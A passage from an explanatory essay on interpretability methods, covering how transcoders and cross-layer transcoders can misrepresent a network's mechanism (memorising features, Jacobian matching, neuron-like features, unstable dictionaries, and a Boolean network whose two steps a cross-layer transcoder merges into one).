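It activates on *p* and outputs *p*. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers also changed, so that they stay inactive on *p*.

This example of what goes wrong uses convenient values that are not Olah's. Let *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and suppose the ordinary feature for *x*₁ has become ReLU(*x*₁ − 0.6*x*₂ − 0.6*x*₃), with matching changes for *x*₂ and *x*₃. On *p*, the ordinary features are inactive, the memorising feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1, and the transcoder's output is correct. If *x*₁ drops to 0.9, the network's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder's become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because a single feature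 produces all three. On the input (1, 1, 0, …), the network returns (1, 1, 0) and the transcoder returns (0.4, 0.4, 0). If most numbers are usually zero, such inputs are rare enough in training to add little to the average error.

By the tests in the previous section, the transcoder is a separate model near *p*. The memorising feature isn't part of the network, and the same change to the input has different effects in the transcoder and the network. Someone who labelled the feature by looking at what activates it would have no reason to suspect a problem, because the feature reliably responds to one thing.

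According to Olah, a memorising feature of this kind forms only if the training data contain a repeated point and training rewards sparsity. Repetition makes it worthwhile to use a feature for a single input, and the sparsity reward favours that feature over the correct solution, which needs three active features on *p* instead of one. When he varied both conditions, the amount of memorisation depended on their product. His sparsity penalty was based on the tanh function, which levels off as activation grows and so comes closer to counting active features. With the usual penalty on total activation, the transcoders learned duplicate features and were generally messier.

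A feature that memorises a data point would be correct if the network had memorised that point too. Language models very likely memorise some of their training text, which is full of repeated passages. A transcoder feature that responds only to a famous sentence could therefore be an accurate finding or an artefact, and a researcher can't tell which from its activations alone.

### Comparing how the outputs change

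The example suggests a remedy, because the network and the transcoder give the same output on *p* but respond differently to small changes in it. The Jacobian is the table of these responses, where each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. For the first three numbers at *p*, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on the corresponding input. With the convenient values above, the transcoder's Jacobian has ones in all nine places.

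In **Jacobian matching**, researchers add a penalty to the training loss for the squared difference between the two tables:

‖*J*(MLP) − *J*(TC)‖²

Calculating both tables in full would take a great deal of computation for a real layer. Instead, one can choose a random direction and compare how the two outputs change along it. On average, this gives the same penalty, up to a constant.

Another reason Olah chooses the Jacobian is that many sets of weights can describe the same mechanism in a layer. For example, reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change the mechanism. In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian on a given input is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights multiplied by its input weights, so neither change affects it. Across many inputs, the Jacobian also shows which neurons are active together.

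In the toy network, the penalty removed the memorising feature, but the ordinary features for the three numbers in *p* still pointed slightly in the wrong direction.

Training can also match the Jacobian without reproducing the mechanism, by producing a feature with large weights and a very negative offset. The feature is barely active, so it adds little to a penalty on total activation, but it responds strongly to small changes, so it can correct the Jacobian. This resembles gradient masking in research on adversarial attacks, where a network learns to manipulate its own gradients. The tanh penalty helps because it penalises slight activity relatively more. Olah also suggests penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, but doesn't report a test of this.

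Even a genuine perfect match might be undesirable because of superposition. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for it and nine small ones that are side effects of sharing the neurons. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would also reproduce these side effects. Some mismatch is therefore acceptable, but the note doesn't give a threshold, so it is hard to use the Jacobian as a pass-or-fail test.

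### Features that are nearly neurons

Nobody has a list of the correct features for a trained language model, but transcoder features can be compared with its neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked how many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons. They used 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

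Each neuron in these models is gated. It passes one weighted sum of the input through a function similar to ReLU, then multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign, and worked out the input direction to which each unit mainly responds. They called a transcoder feature a **neuron feature** if its encoder vector was close to that direction and its decoder vector was close to the same neuron's output direction. "Close" meant a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 (1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle). In most of the transcoders, the neuron features formed a visibly separate cluster.

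With the 0.6 threshold, at a layer two thirds of the way through each model, neuron features accounted for 38% to 83% of all feature activations. They made up a much smaller share of the dictionary, because on average they were active more than ten times as often as other features. In one series of transcoders for Gemma 3, their share of activations rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest, and their share of the dictionary rose from 6% to 37%.

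The paper's summary, that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers, is only roughly right. With the 0.7 threshold, their average share over the second half of each model's layers ranged from 14% to 59%, and it reached half for seven of the 13 transcoders. Over the first half, it ranged from 10% to 46%. Neuron features also made up about 40% or more of the features in the last third of the layers in attribution graphs.

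This is encouraging for the parts reading. A neuron is a component of the original network, and there is good reason to say that a feature that reads and writes along the same directions represents it. But the match isn't exact. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron. The difference may be useful, because a neuron's strongest activations tend to have a clearer meaning than its weaker ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski had a language model match text excerpts to the unit the excerpts activated. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but worse with neurons when the test included weaker ones. However, a researcher who only wants to find the neurons doesn't need a transcoder.

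In the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's was about 0.3. Using only the neuron features gave the same result, while using only the remaining features gave about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons, which requires no training, matched or beat the whole transcoder.

Superposition could explain part of this, but probably not most of it. If a feature were spread over several neurons, its effect would be a combination of theirs and should still appear in the layer's Jacobian. A stronger reservation is that the Jacobian describes only very small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they didn't evaluate faithfulness under interventions in general.

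They did intervene in one case study, on addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier work had traced the skill to 28 neurons in one layer. They found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the layer's output. Of these, 63 had decoder vectors close to one of the neurons' and 24 did not. Subtracting all 87 features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Subtracting the 63 alone lowered it to 75.2%, and subtracting the 24 alone had no noticeable effect. The paper concludes that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. But if they did nothing, removing them along with the 63 shouldn't have lowered accuracy by a further 45 points. They might instead duplicate information that the 63 carry, so that removing both groups does much more damage than removing either one.

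### What the other features are

Many of the features that don't match a neuron seem to be left over from the random encoder vectors that training starts with. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoders of features that match a neuron had typically ended up at right angles to their starting vectors, whereas the others still had a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. In a separate experiment, the encoders started along neuron directions instead. The transcoder reached the same loss faster, but the share of features with an encoder at least moderately similar to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. The loss evidently doesn't determine where many of the encoders point, although the encoder is supposed to represent what triggers the layer.

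Some of the other features have a clear meaning. One group responds to common pairs of words, such as "social security". For each of 1,500 such pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected the pair, then looked at the text that activated each most. That text contained the pair 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons.

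Other features combine a few neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", the active neurons in one layer include one that responds to "red" and "transparent", one that responds to colours in general, and one that responds to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder for that layer had two features that responded only to "red", and a weighted sum of four neurons closely approximated each feature's decoder vector. Such a "red" feature could be a correct abstraction of what the neurons jointly do, like the sum *S* in the previous section, even though the layer has no "red" neuron. The paper leaves open whether the model represents these features. Settling this would require changing the neurons together and checking the effect.

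The transcoders and neurons also ranked differently on two measures that people often treat as one. The transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately than the most active neurons did. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained linear correction to the neurons' output, the neurons gave a replacement model whose predictions were closer to the original's. They infer that some of what transcoders capture makes no difference to behaviour. The comparison somewhat favoured the neurons, though, because they trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions and gave the transcoders no such correction.

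A further experiment suggests that the problem isn't specific to sparse features. New gated MLP layers were trained to copy one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The largest had the same architecture and the same number of neurons as the original, 10,240, so an exact copy was possible in principle. It left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in it. Halving the width cut this share to 28.2%. At an eighth of the width, the copy still explained about 85% of the variance, but only 0.9% of the original neurons had a close match. Accurate outputs are therefore poor evidence that a substitute has the same parts as the original, even when it is large enough to contain them all.

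### A network with known units

A fair objection to these comparisons is that neurons may be the wrong standard. If ordinary neurons are polysemantic, a transcoder that ignores them could be right to do so. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoid this problem by training a language model whose neurons are readable from the start. The model has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute on any token. (Networks with sparse weights, by contrast, limit the connections between neurons.)

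The restriction makes each neuron specialise. One responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. In an automated test, a language model described each neuron from examples, then used the description to predict which new text would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for these neurons and 60.5% of the time for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

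Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, as if they didn't know its neurons. Each had 8,192 features and allowed eight to be active, like the layer itself. For every true neuron, they found the learned vector closest to the neuron's output vector. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the sparse autoencoder's error in reproducing the layer's output. It did better in every variation, including different sparsity levels and two other training schemes.

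It is surprising that the sparse autoencoder did worse than the transcoder, because it receives the layer's output directly and only has to split it into eight known vectors, while the transcoder has to predict that output from the layer's input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that having to reproduce the layer's behaviour rules out features that are merely convenient for reconstructing its output. This supports the use of transcoders. It also suggests that modelling the layer's computation rather than its representation gives them better information, although it exposes them to errors like the one at *p*.

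In absolute terms, though, the transcoder's result is less impressive. It could have copied the layer exactly, and its error was only about 1%, but the directions it learned were on average far from the true ones. On the input side, which shows what activates each neuron, it scored 0.564. Random vectors would have scored about 0.23, since each neuron has 8,192 candidates in a space of only 256 dimensions. The input and output scores are also somewhat generous, because the feature that best matches what a neuron reads may not be the one that best matches what it writes.

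More features might have helped, since in the layer of Gemma 3 4B, the share of neurons whose output direction had a close match rose from 78% to 93% when Shabalin and Piotrowski increased a transcoder from 32,000 to 256,000 features. But the Sparse Transformer should be an unusually easy case, because its neurons already have the sparsity that a transcoder is trained to find. A researcher who replaces an ordinary layer can't count on recovering its units more accurately than in the Sparse Transformer.

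The same testbed shows why ordinary neurons are hard to read. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, and its weights resembled a weighted average of theirs. One neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. If a transcoder recovered the 8,192 original neurons from the smaller layer alone, those neurons would describe very well what the smaller layer does, and even where it came from, but they wouldn't be its components, because it has only 1,024.

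### Different dictionaries for the same activations

If learned features are the network's parts, two researchers who study the same network should find roughly the same ones. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, for one layer of GPT-2 small. It defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

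To test whether a small dictionary was complete, they added entries to it from a larger one. If an entry improved the reconstruction, it contributed something new. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated something already there, and they could swap it for its counterparts. They found both kinds. The 1,536-entry dictionary, for example, had an entry for "make sure" that resembled nothing in the 768-entry one. New entries like this show that small dictionaries are incomplete.

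Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which is that a single entry can combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the entries of a large dictionary to see whether they would split into simpler parts. The entry for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, German and several other parts, including words that start with a capital E. The parts explained 55% of the variation among the entries, so the breakdown was far from complete, but many entries were evidently compounds.

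They blame the sparsity penalty. Imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six entries can describe any coloured shape by activating two of them. A dictionary of nine can have an entry for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no new information. Olah's memorising feature arises in the same way, by combining three features into one to reduce activity. In a sparse autoencoder, the combined entry makes the dictionary larger than necessary but is still accurate, because a blue square is present. In a transcoder, it can also misdescribe the mechanism, because it implies that the layer responds to the combination when the layer handles colour and shape separately.

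Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries, trained on the same MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their entries. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on total activation were more consistent across seeds than TopK ones. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a list of the features the model truly uses.

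Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the experiment with transcoders. In TopK transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and just under half of those were neuron features. This fits the paper's view that neurons are most of what transcoders reliably find. But in JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred and only about 13,000 were neuron features. The paper leaves open why those features recur. This exception matters because most of the open transcoders in the comparison are JumpReLU.

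*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the unstable entries. It estimates how likely each entry in a sparse autoencoder is to reappear in another run. The stable entries accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting text, while the unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Different runs still found the same low-dimensional regions of activation space but divided them up differently, so the unstable entries weren't just noise.

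Defenders of the parts reading can reply, as Williams and colleagues do, that a system may have several valid divisions. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. If one transcoder has a single feature for all chemical elements and another has a separate feature for each, both divisions could be valid.

The reply works for differences in grain, but not for every difference. In the absolute-value network, a transcoder with a feature for *p* and one without it give different results when *x*₁ changes, and only one of them matches the network, so they can't both be valid divisions. The comparison with surveyors' axes also fits transcoders less well than sparse autoencoders. Any pair of axes can describe the contents of a plane, but a ReLU switches on along a particular direction. Replacing *x*₁ and *x*₂ with their sum and difference before applying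 the ReLU generally gives a different function, so two transcoders that divide a plane differently will usually give different outputs for some points in it.

Two training runs that produce different features could therefore both be right, but someone would have to test each on the original layer. Where the runs agree only on a region, the safer claim is an abstraction about the whole region, such as that the layer uses it to represent colour.

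## A cross-layer transcoder that reports two steps as one

A per-layer transcoder can misdescribe what an MLP layer does, but it can't leave the layer out. If the layer writes something that affects the output, either a feature in its transcoder writes it too or it ends up in an error node. With a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from an early layer can instead supply part of the output of any later one. The resulting graphs are shorter and easier to follow, but they may leave out steps that the original network takes.

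### The equations

Ameisen and colleagues define a cross-layer transcoder as follows. Let *x*(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and *y*(ℓ) the output of the MLP layer there. The feature activations *a*(ℓ) and the predicted output *ŷ*(ℓ) are

*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))

*ŷ*(ℓ) = *D*(1→ℓ) *a*(1) + *D*(2→ℓ) *a*(2) + … + *D*(ℓ→ℓ) *a*(ℓ)

As in a per-layer transcoder, a feature's activation depends only on the residual stream at its own layer. But the prediction for a layer adds up contributions from the features at that layer and at every earlier one. Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. If every decoder matrix from an earlier layer to a later one is zero, the cross-layer transcoder reduces to a set of per-layer transcoders.

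Researchers train all the layers together, by minimising

Σ ‖*ŷ*(ℓ) − *y*(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* · ‖*d*ᵢ‖ · *a*ᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features in all layers. The vector *d*ᵢ is feature *i*'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and ‖*d*ᵢ‖ is its length. The constants *c* and λ set the shape and strength of the penalty. Because tanh levels off at 1, any strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty.

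### One feature for a repeated signal

Cross-layer transcoders are designed this way because several layers of a network often write the same signal. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and each layer rescales the stream before reading it. Anything written early therefore becomes weaker relative to the rest unless later layers write it again. Ameisen and colleagues observed this growth in their 18-layer research model. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature each time a layer strengthens the signal. The graph then has several nodes for what is conceptually one computation, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) puts it.

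Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is Denmark. With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a path of length 7 that consists entirely of Copenhagen features. With a cross-layer transcoder, the whole path collapses into features in layer 1. This saves the researcher from sorting seven near-duplicates by hand. It also reduces the risk that one missing feature in a chain of seven will prevent the researcher from tracing the signal back any further.

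The reported average path length from tokens to output is 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones, each with 10 million features. These figures appear next to links to two graphs for a capital-city analogy, so they may describe that prompt rather than an average over many prompts.

But the per-layer graph for Copenhagen contains more than repetition. The Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder has a different causal structure from the original network, and that it is mechanistically unfaithful here if the original also has this back-and-forth.

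So it matters whether a series of layers is working on one feature or on several. Lange and co-authors distinguish cross-layer superposition from multi-step circuits. In cross-layer superposition, consecutive layers act like one wide layer, each adding to the same feature without depending on what the others wrote. In a multi-step circuit, one layer writes an intermediate result and a later layer turns it into something else. They propose to tell the two apart by preventing the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote. This should break the behaviour in a multi-step circuit but not in cross-layer superposition.

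The Copenhagen chain seems to be an intermediate case. Each layer presumably reads the signal it strengthens, so cutting a connection would weaken the signal without changing its meaning.

### A network with two known steps

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and co-authors show that a cross-layer transcoder can merge a real multi-step circuit into one step. They use a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes

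(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*)

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The expression is true if *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Layer 0 has four neurons:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)

*f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)

*h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

If *a* is true and *b* is false, *e* is 1. If it's the other way round, *f* is 1. If *a* and *b* match, both are 0. The neurons *g* and *h* do the same for *c* and *d*. Layer 1 has a single neuron:

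*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

If both pairs differ, the four values add up to 2 and *i* is 1. If only one pair differs, they add up to 1 and *i* is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

Lange and co-authors trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. It reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly. On average, about two features were active in layer 0, and none were active in layer 1 on any input.

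Only eight layer-0 features are in use, and together they form a lookup table. Four correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and each of these features writes the intermediate values to layer 0's output and the final answer to layer 1's. The other four detect when one of the pairs matches and correct the outputs.

Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but they kept both steps. The layer-1 encoder learned to read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, although *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* were still available in the residual stream, and its features were active only when the answer was true. Since both kinds of transcoder had zero error, reconstruction error can't distinguish the correct account from the incorrect one.

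### Setting one value by hand

On the input *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 and *d* = −1, the first pair matches, so *e* and *f* are 0. The second pair differs, so *g* is 1 and *h* is 0. The four add up to 1, so *i* is 0, and the transcoder gives the same value.

Now suppose someone holds *e* at 1 after layer 0 has run. In the original network, the sum rises to 2 and *i* becomes 1. In the substitute, *i* stays at 0. The features that write *i* respond only to *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which haven't changed, and there is no active feature in layer 1 to respond to *e*. (This assumes that the unused layer-1 features stay inactive. One of them might switch on, because *e* is never 1 in training when *a* and *b* match, but training gave it no reason to write the right answer.)

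An effect that is missing altogether is strong evidence of a separate model.

The substitute is still an exact abstraction of the network if the only variables are the four inputs and the output. Changing any input from true to false has the same effect on *i* in both. The abstraction becomes false once it includes *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, because the substitute then implies that *i* doesn't depend on them. An attribution graph would contain the same error, with arrows that run directly from the features in layer 0 to the answer.

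A common way of checking graphs could also miss it. On the input *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1, *d* = −1, the values *e*, *g* and *i* are all 1. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that a single feature writes all three, and a researcher wants to suppress it in the original network. She subtracts its contributions to both layers as the network runs. Removing *e* and *g* already lowers *i* to 0, so subtracting the feature's contribution to *i* as well lowers it to −1.

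Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding the layers at those values. Here, this would hold *i* at 0, as the graph predicts, whether or not layer 1 uses *e* and *g*. They point out that such experiments are nearly certain to confirm a graph's direct effects, so the informative results are the downstream effects. In this network, the researcher would learn more by removing only what the feature writes to layer 0. According to the graph, *i* should stay at 1 because the feature's contribution to layer 1 remains, but in the original network it falls to 0.

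### Why training favours the shortcut

The shortcut lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a feature writes to *N* layers, with a decoder vector of length 1 for each. Concatenating these vectors gives a vector of length √*N*, by Pythagoras. A feature that writes to nine layers therefore counts as 3 in the penalty, while nine separate features, one in each layer, count as 9 in total.

The tanh can make the difference even larger. If *c* · *a*ᵢ is 1, the penalty is 9 × tanh(1), or about 6.9, for the nine separate features and tanh(3), or about 1.0, for the single feature. TopK transcoders don't penalise decoder vectors, so writing to more layers adds no penalty.

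A shallow network can often imitate a deep one, but it usually needs many more units. Lange and co-authors accept this, but the penalty doesn't discourage a large lookup table, because it applies only to features that are active. In the Boolean network, a transcoder could have a separate feature for each of the 12 inputs on which layer 0 does anything. At most one would be active at a time, so the transcoder would be very sparse, though large for a five-neuron network.

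They acknowledge that the number of possible inputs limits the shortcut. A table for 16 inputs is much easier to learn than one for everything that might appear in a paragraph of text, so a transcoder for a language model may have to keep more of the real steps. Cross-layer graphs do contain intermediate steps. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, "sport" features led to "say a sport" features before the graph reached "basketball".

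A standard measure of graph quality, the replacement score, may also favour short paths. It is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 generally scored higher than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, although the gap wasn't dramatic. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report scores of 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for the per-layer one.

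On the same prompt, the completeness scores barely differed, at 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the per-layer ones. This score estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. If each step of a path keeps that share of the signal, 0.80 becomes about 0.60 over 2.3 steps, and 0.78 becomes about 0.40 over 3.7 steps. These are close to the two replacement scores. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that cross-layer transcoders score higher mostly because their paths have fewer steps at which to lose signal. Skipping a real step would raise their score as much as merging a repeated one.

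### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

Nobody knows the correct circuits in a real language model, so Lange and co-authors looked for signs of the same thing there. If early features reproduce the outputs of later layers, a cross-layer transcoder should have more active features in early layers than in late ones.

Lange and co-authors trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 features per layer. They aimed for an L0 of about 12 to 15 per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, L0 was often more than three times as high in layer 0 as in later layers, while it was similar across layers in the per-layer transcoders. They trained the per-layer transcoders jointly too, with one loss summed over all layers, so joint training can't explain the difference.

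This fits their hypothesis, but if GPT-2 repeats many signals from layer to layer, a cross-layer transcoder that merges them correctly will also have most of its active features in the early layers. Lange and co-authors concede that a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to one that bypasses the layers in between.

For the second comparison, they used existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. They drew attribution graphs for a mixture of memorised texts, invented prompts and ordinary sentences from the internet, then added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. (The number of prompts is 60 in the text but 45 in a figure caption.) With per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly linearly from the first layer to the last. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

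Some of this contrast comes from the way these graphs assign credit. An arrow from a cross-layer feature combines the effects of what the feature writes at every layer. If a layer-1 feature writes a vector at layer 20 that raises the probability of a word, the graph credits layer 1. Even a cross-layer transcoder that merged only true repetitions would therefore shift credit towards earlier layers. The two sets of transcoders also came from different projects, so other differences in training might matter. The GPT-2 comparison controlled for most of these differences.

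Comparing outputs doesn't settle which kind of transcoder is closer to the original. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares the two kinds in an image model and finds that they behave very similarly when they replace its MLP layers. Both work well for late layers and do worse when they replace all the layers on all parts of the image. The paper continues with cross-layer transcoders because only they show explicit contributions from one layer to another. In the Boolean network, though, such a contribution had no counterpart in the original. Perturbation tests on the 18-layer language model don't clearly favour either kind, since both matched the direction of the original's responses about equally well.

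### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The disagreement is easier to judge on a single prompt. The MIT licence, a short text distributed with much free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B has memorised it and predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and co-authors wanted to know whether the model uses the same circuits for memorised text as for ordinary language, or a separate mechanism.

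With per-layer transcoders, they found two supernodes in late layers at the word "or". The features in the first promote any form of "sell", such as "sold", "selling" or "sale". The features in the second activate on lists of present-tense verbs and promote more of them, such as "build", "move" and "bake". Together, the two supernodes favour "sell", which fits both patterns. The first supernode receives input from features for "and/or" and for software licences, and directly from words specific to the MIT licence, which might be the memorised part. On this account, Gemma uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a correction from memory.

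The cross-layer transcoder has a feature that promotes "sell" and another that activates on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both receive most of their input from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active nearly all the time. No counterpart to the present-tense features was found. On this account, Gemma looks up a memorised string without using grammar.

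The first account, unlike the second, predicts that Gemma will treat an unfamiliar licence with a similar list of verbs in much the same way. Lange and co-authors wrote such a licence, and the same present-tense features were active. Suppressing them changed the predicted verbs from forms like "publish" to forms like "publishing", just as it had changed "sell" to "selling" in the real licence. The researchers also had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features activated where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without.

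These are interventions on Gemma itself, so they show that the directions matter in the original network and not only in the transcoders. This is good evidence that the cross-layer graph left something out. Absorbing the step into a feature for the MIT licence might have been reasonable if the step occurred only there, but it occurs elsewhere too. The evidence is weaker that the rest of the per-layer account is correct, because suppressing a direction doesn't show why Gemma activates it. The features also missed nine of the 20 lists, so "present-tense verbs" doesn't quite describe what they detect.

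Lange and co-authors say that the per-layer transcoders could be wrong here. Gemma might use a shallow lookup for the licence, in which case the cross-layer transcoder would describe it correctly and the per-layer ones would show intermediate structure that isn't there. An account with more steps isn't necessarily right, and a single-layer transcoder can misrepresent even the layer it replaces, as the absolute-value network showed. The verb features are in layers 22 and 25 of Gemma-2-2B, near the end, and late layers are where the Gemma 3 transcoders tested by Shabalin and Piotrowski did worse than the most active neurons, with Jacobian cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 lower.

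Lange mentions in a comment that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences, which should be the simplest case for them, and that he and his co-authors can't yet explain why. If Gemma processed memorised text by a shallow lookup, a transcoder biased towards shallow lookups should do especially well on it. The result counts a little against the memorisation account, but the comment gives no details of the failure.

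### Is a wrong mechanism a problem if the predictions are right?

The LessWrong commenter who cares about unfaithful circuits only when they lead to wrong predictions asked Lange and co-authors for inputs on which the Boolean network and its transcoder give different outputs. The commenter suggested trying numbers other than 1 and −1.

Such inputs are easy to find for a simplified lookup table. Suppose one feature stands for the input *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1, *d* = −1 and has the activation ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3), with similar features for the other three inputs that make the expression true. Now let *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 0. In the original network, *e* is 2, the other three neurons are 0, and *i* is 1. In the lookup table, *a* − *b* + *c* − *d* is 3, so the feature is inactive, as are the others, and *i* is 0. The original's output has no logical meaning, since 2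 isn't a truth value, but a substitute with the same mechanism would produce it too. The trained transcoder has different weights, so it might diverge from the original on different inputs.

Lange liked the idea and agreed that a faithful substitute should behave like the original on other data. But he doesn't think this is enough, and he meant his example of the two ways to multiply to show that.

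If the Boolean network's inputs really are limited to true and false, the commenter's standard has a strange result. There are only 16 possible inputs and the transcoder was trained on all of them, so no new input could count against it. Yet it would mislead anyone who wanted to check that the network compares each pair before it answers. Lange and co-authors want to make this kind of check, to tell whether a model that solves a maths problem does the intermediate calculations or recalls the answer, and whether its written reasoning matches what it computes. A method that tends to represent calculation as recall is badly suited to this.

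The two positions may be closer than they look. An edited value of *e* is an unfamiliar input to layer 1. If predictions about internal changes count as well as those about new prompts, the lookup table would also fail the commenter's standard.

Another commenter asked whether the result matters, given that one layer can solve this task. Lange replied that no one-layer account of this network could be faithful, because the network takes two steps. This seems right. The same lookup table could accurately describe a different network that had learned the function in one layer.

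### Possible remedies

Lange and co-authors propose several changes to training but hadn't systematically tested any of them when they wrote. One is to penalise large differences in L0 between layers, though they worry this would force a transcoder to learn features for layers that do very little. Another is to reward features whose activations correlate with those of neurons in the same layer, so that the transcoder's features have to reflect what each layer is doing.

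A third is to let each feature write only to a few nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a full cross-layer transcoder needs decoders for 3,240 pairs of layers. A limit of five layers per feature would reduce this to about 400, so training would take much less compute. Features could no longer jump from the start of the network to the end, but they could still skip steps within their range. The Boolean network's two steps are in adjacent layers, so only a limit of one layer would rule out its shortcut, and that would turn the cross-layer transcoder back into per-layer transcoders.

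The remedy they considered most promising is to change the penalty so that it adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. A feature that writes to nine layers would then count as 9 rather than 3, the same as nine separate features. Jakob Hansen tried this when training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3, a family of open models, and didn't see much difference in how L0 varied between layers. The change also gave the decoder vectors a wider range of lengths, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh.

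The tanh may be part of the reason. With the same numbers as before, the change raises its input from 3 to 9, but the tanh of either is almost exactly 1. The penalty would still be about 1.0 for one feature that writes to nine layers and about 6.9 for nine separate features. Hansen describes his test as a small experiment and suggests adding a term outside the tanh that penalises the lengths directly.

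## An 18-layer model rewritten for a single prompt

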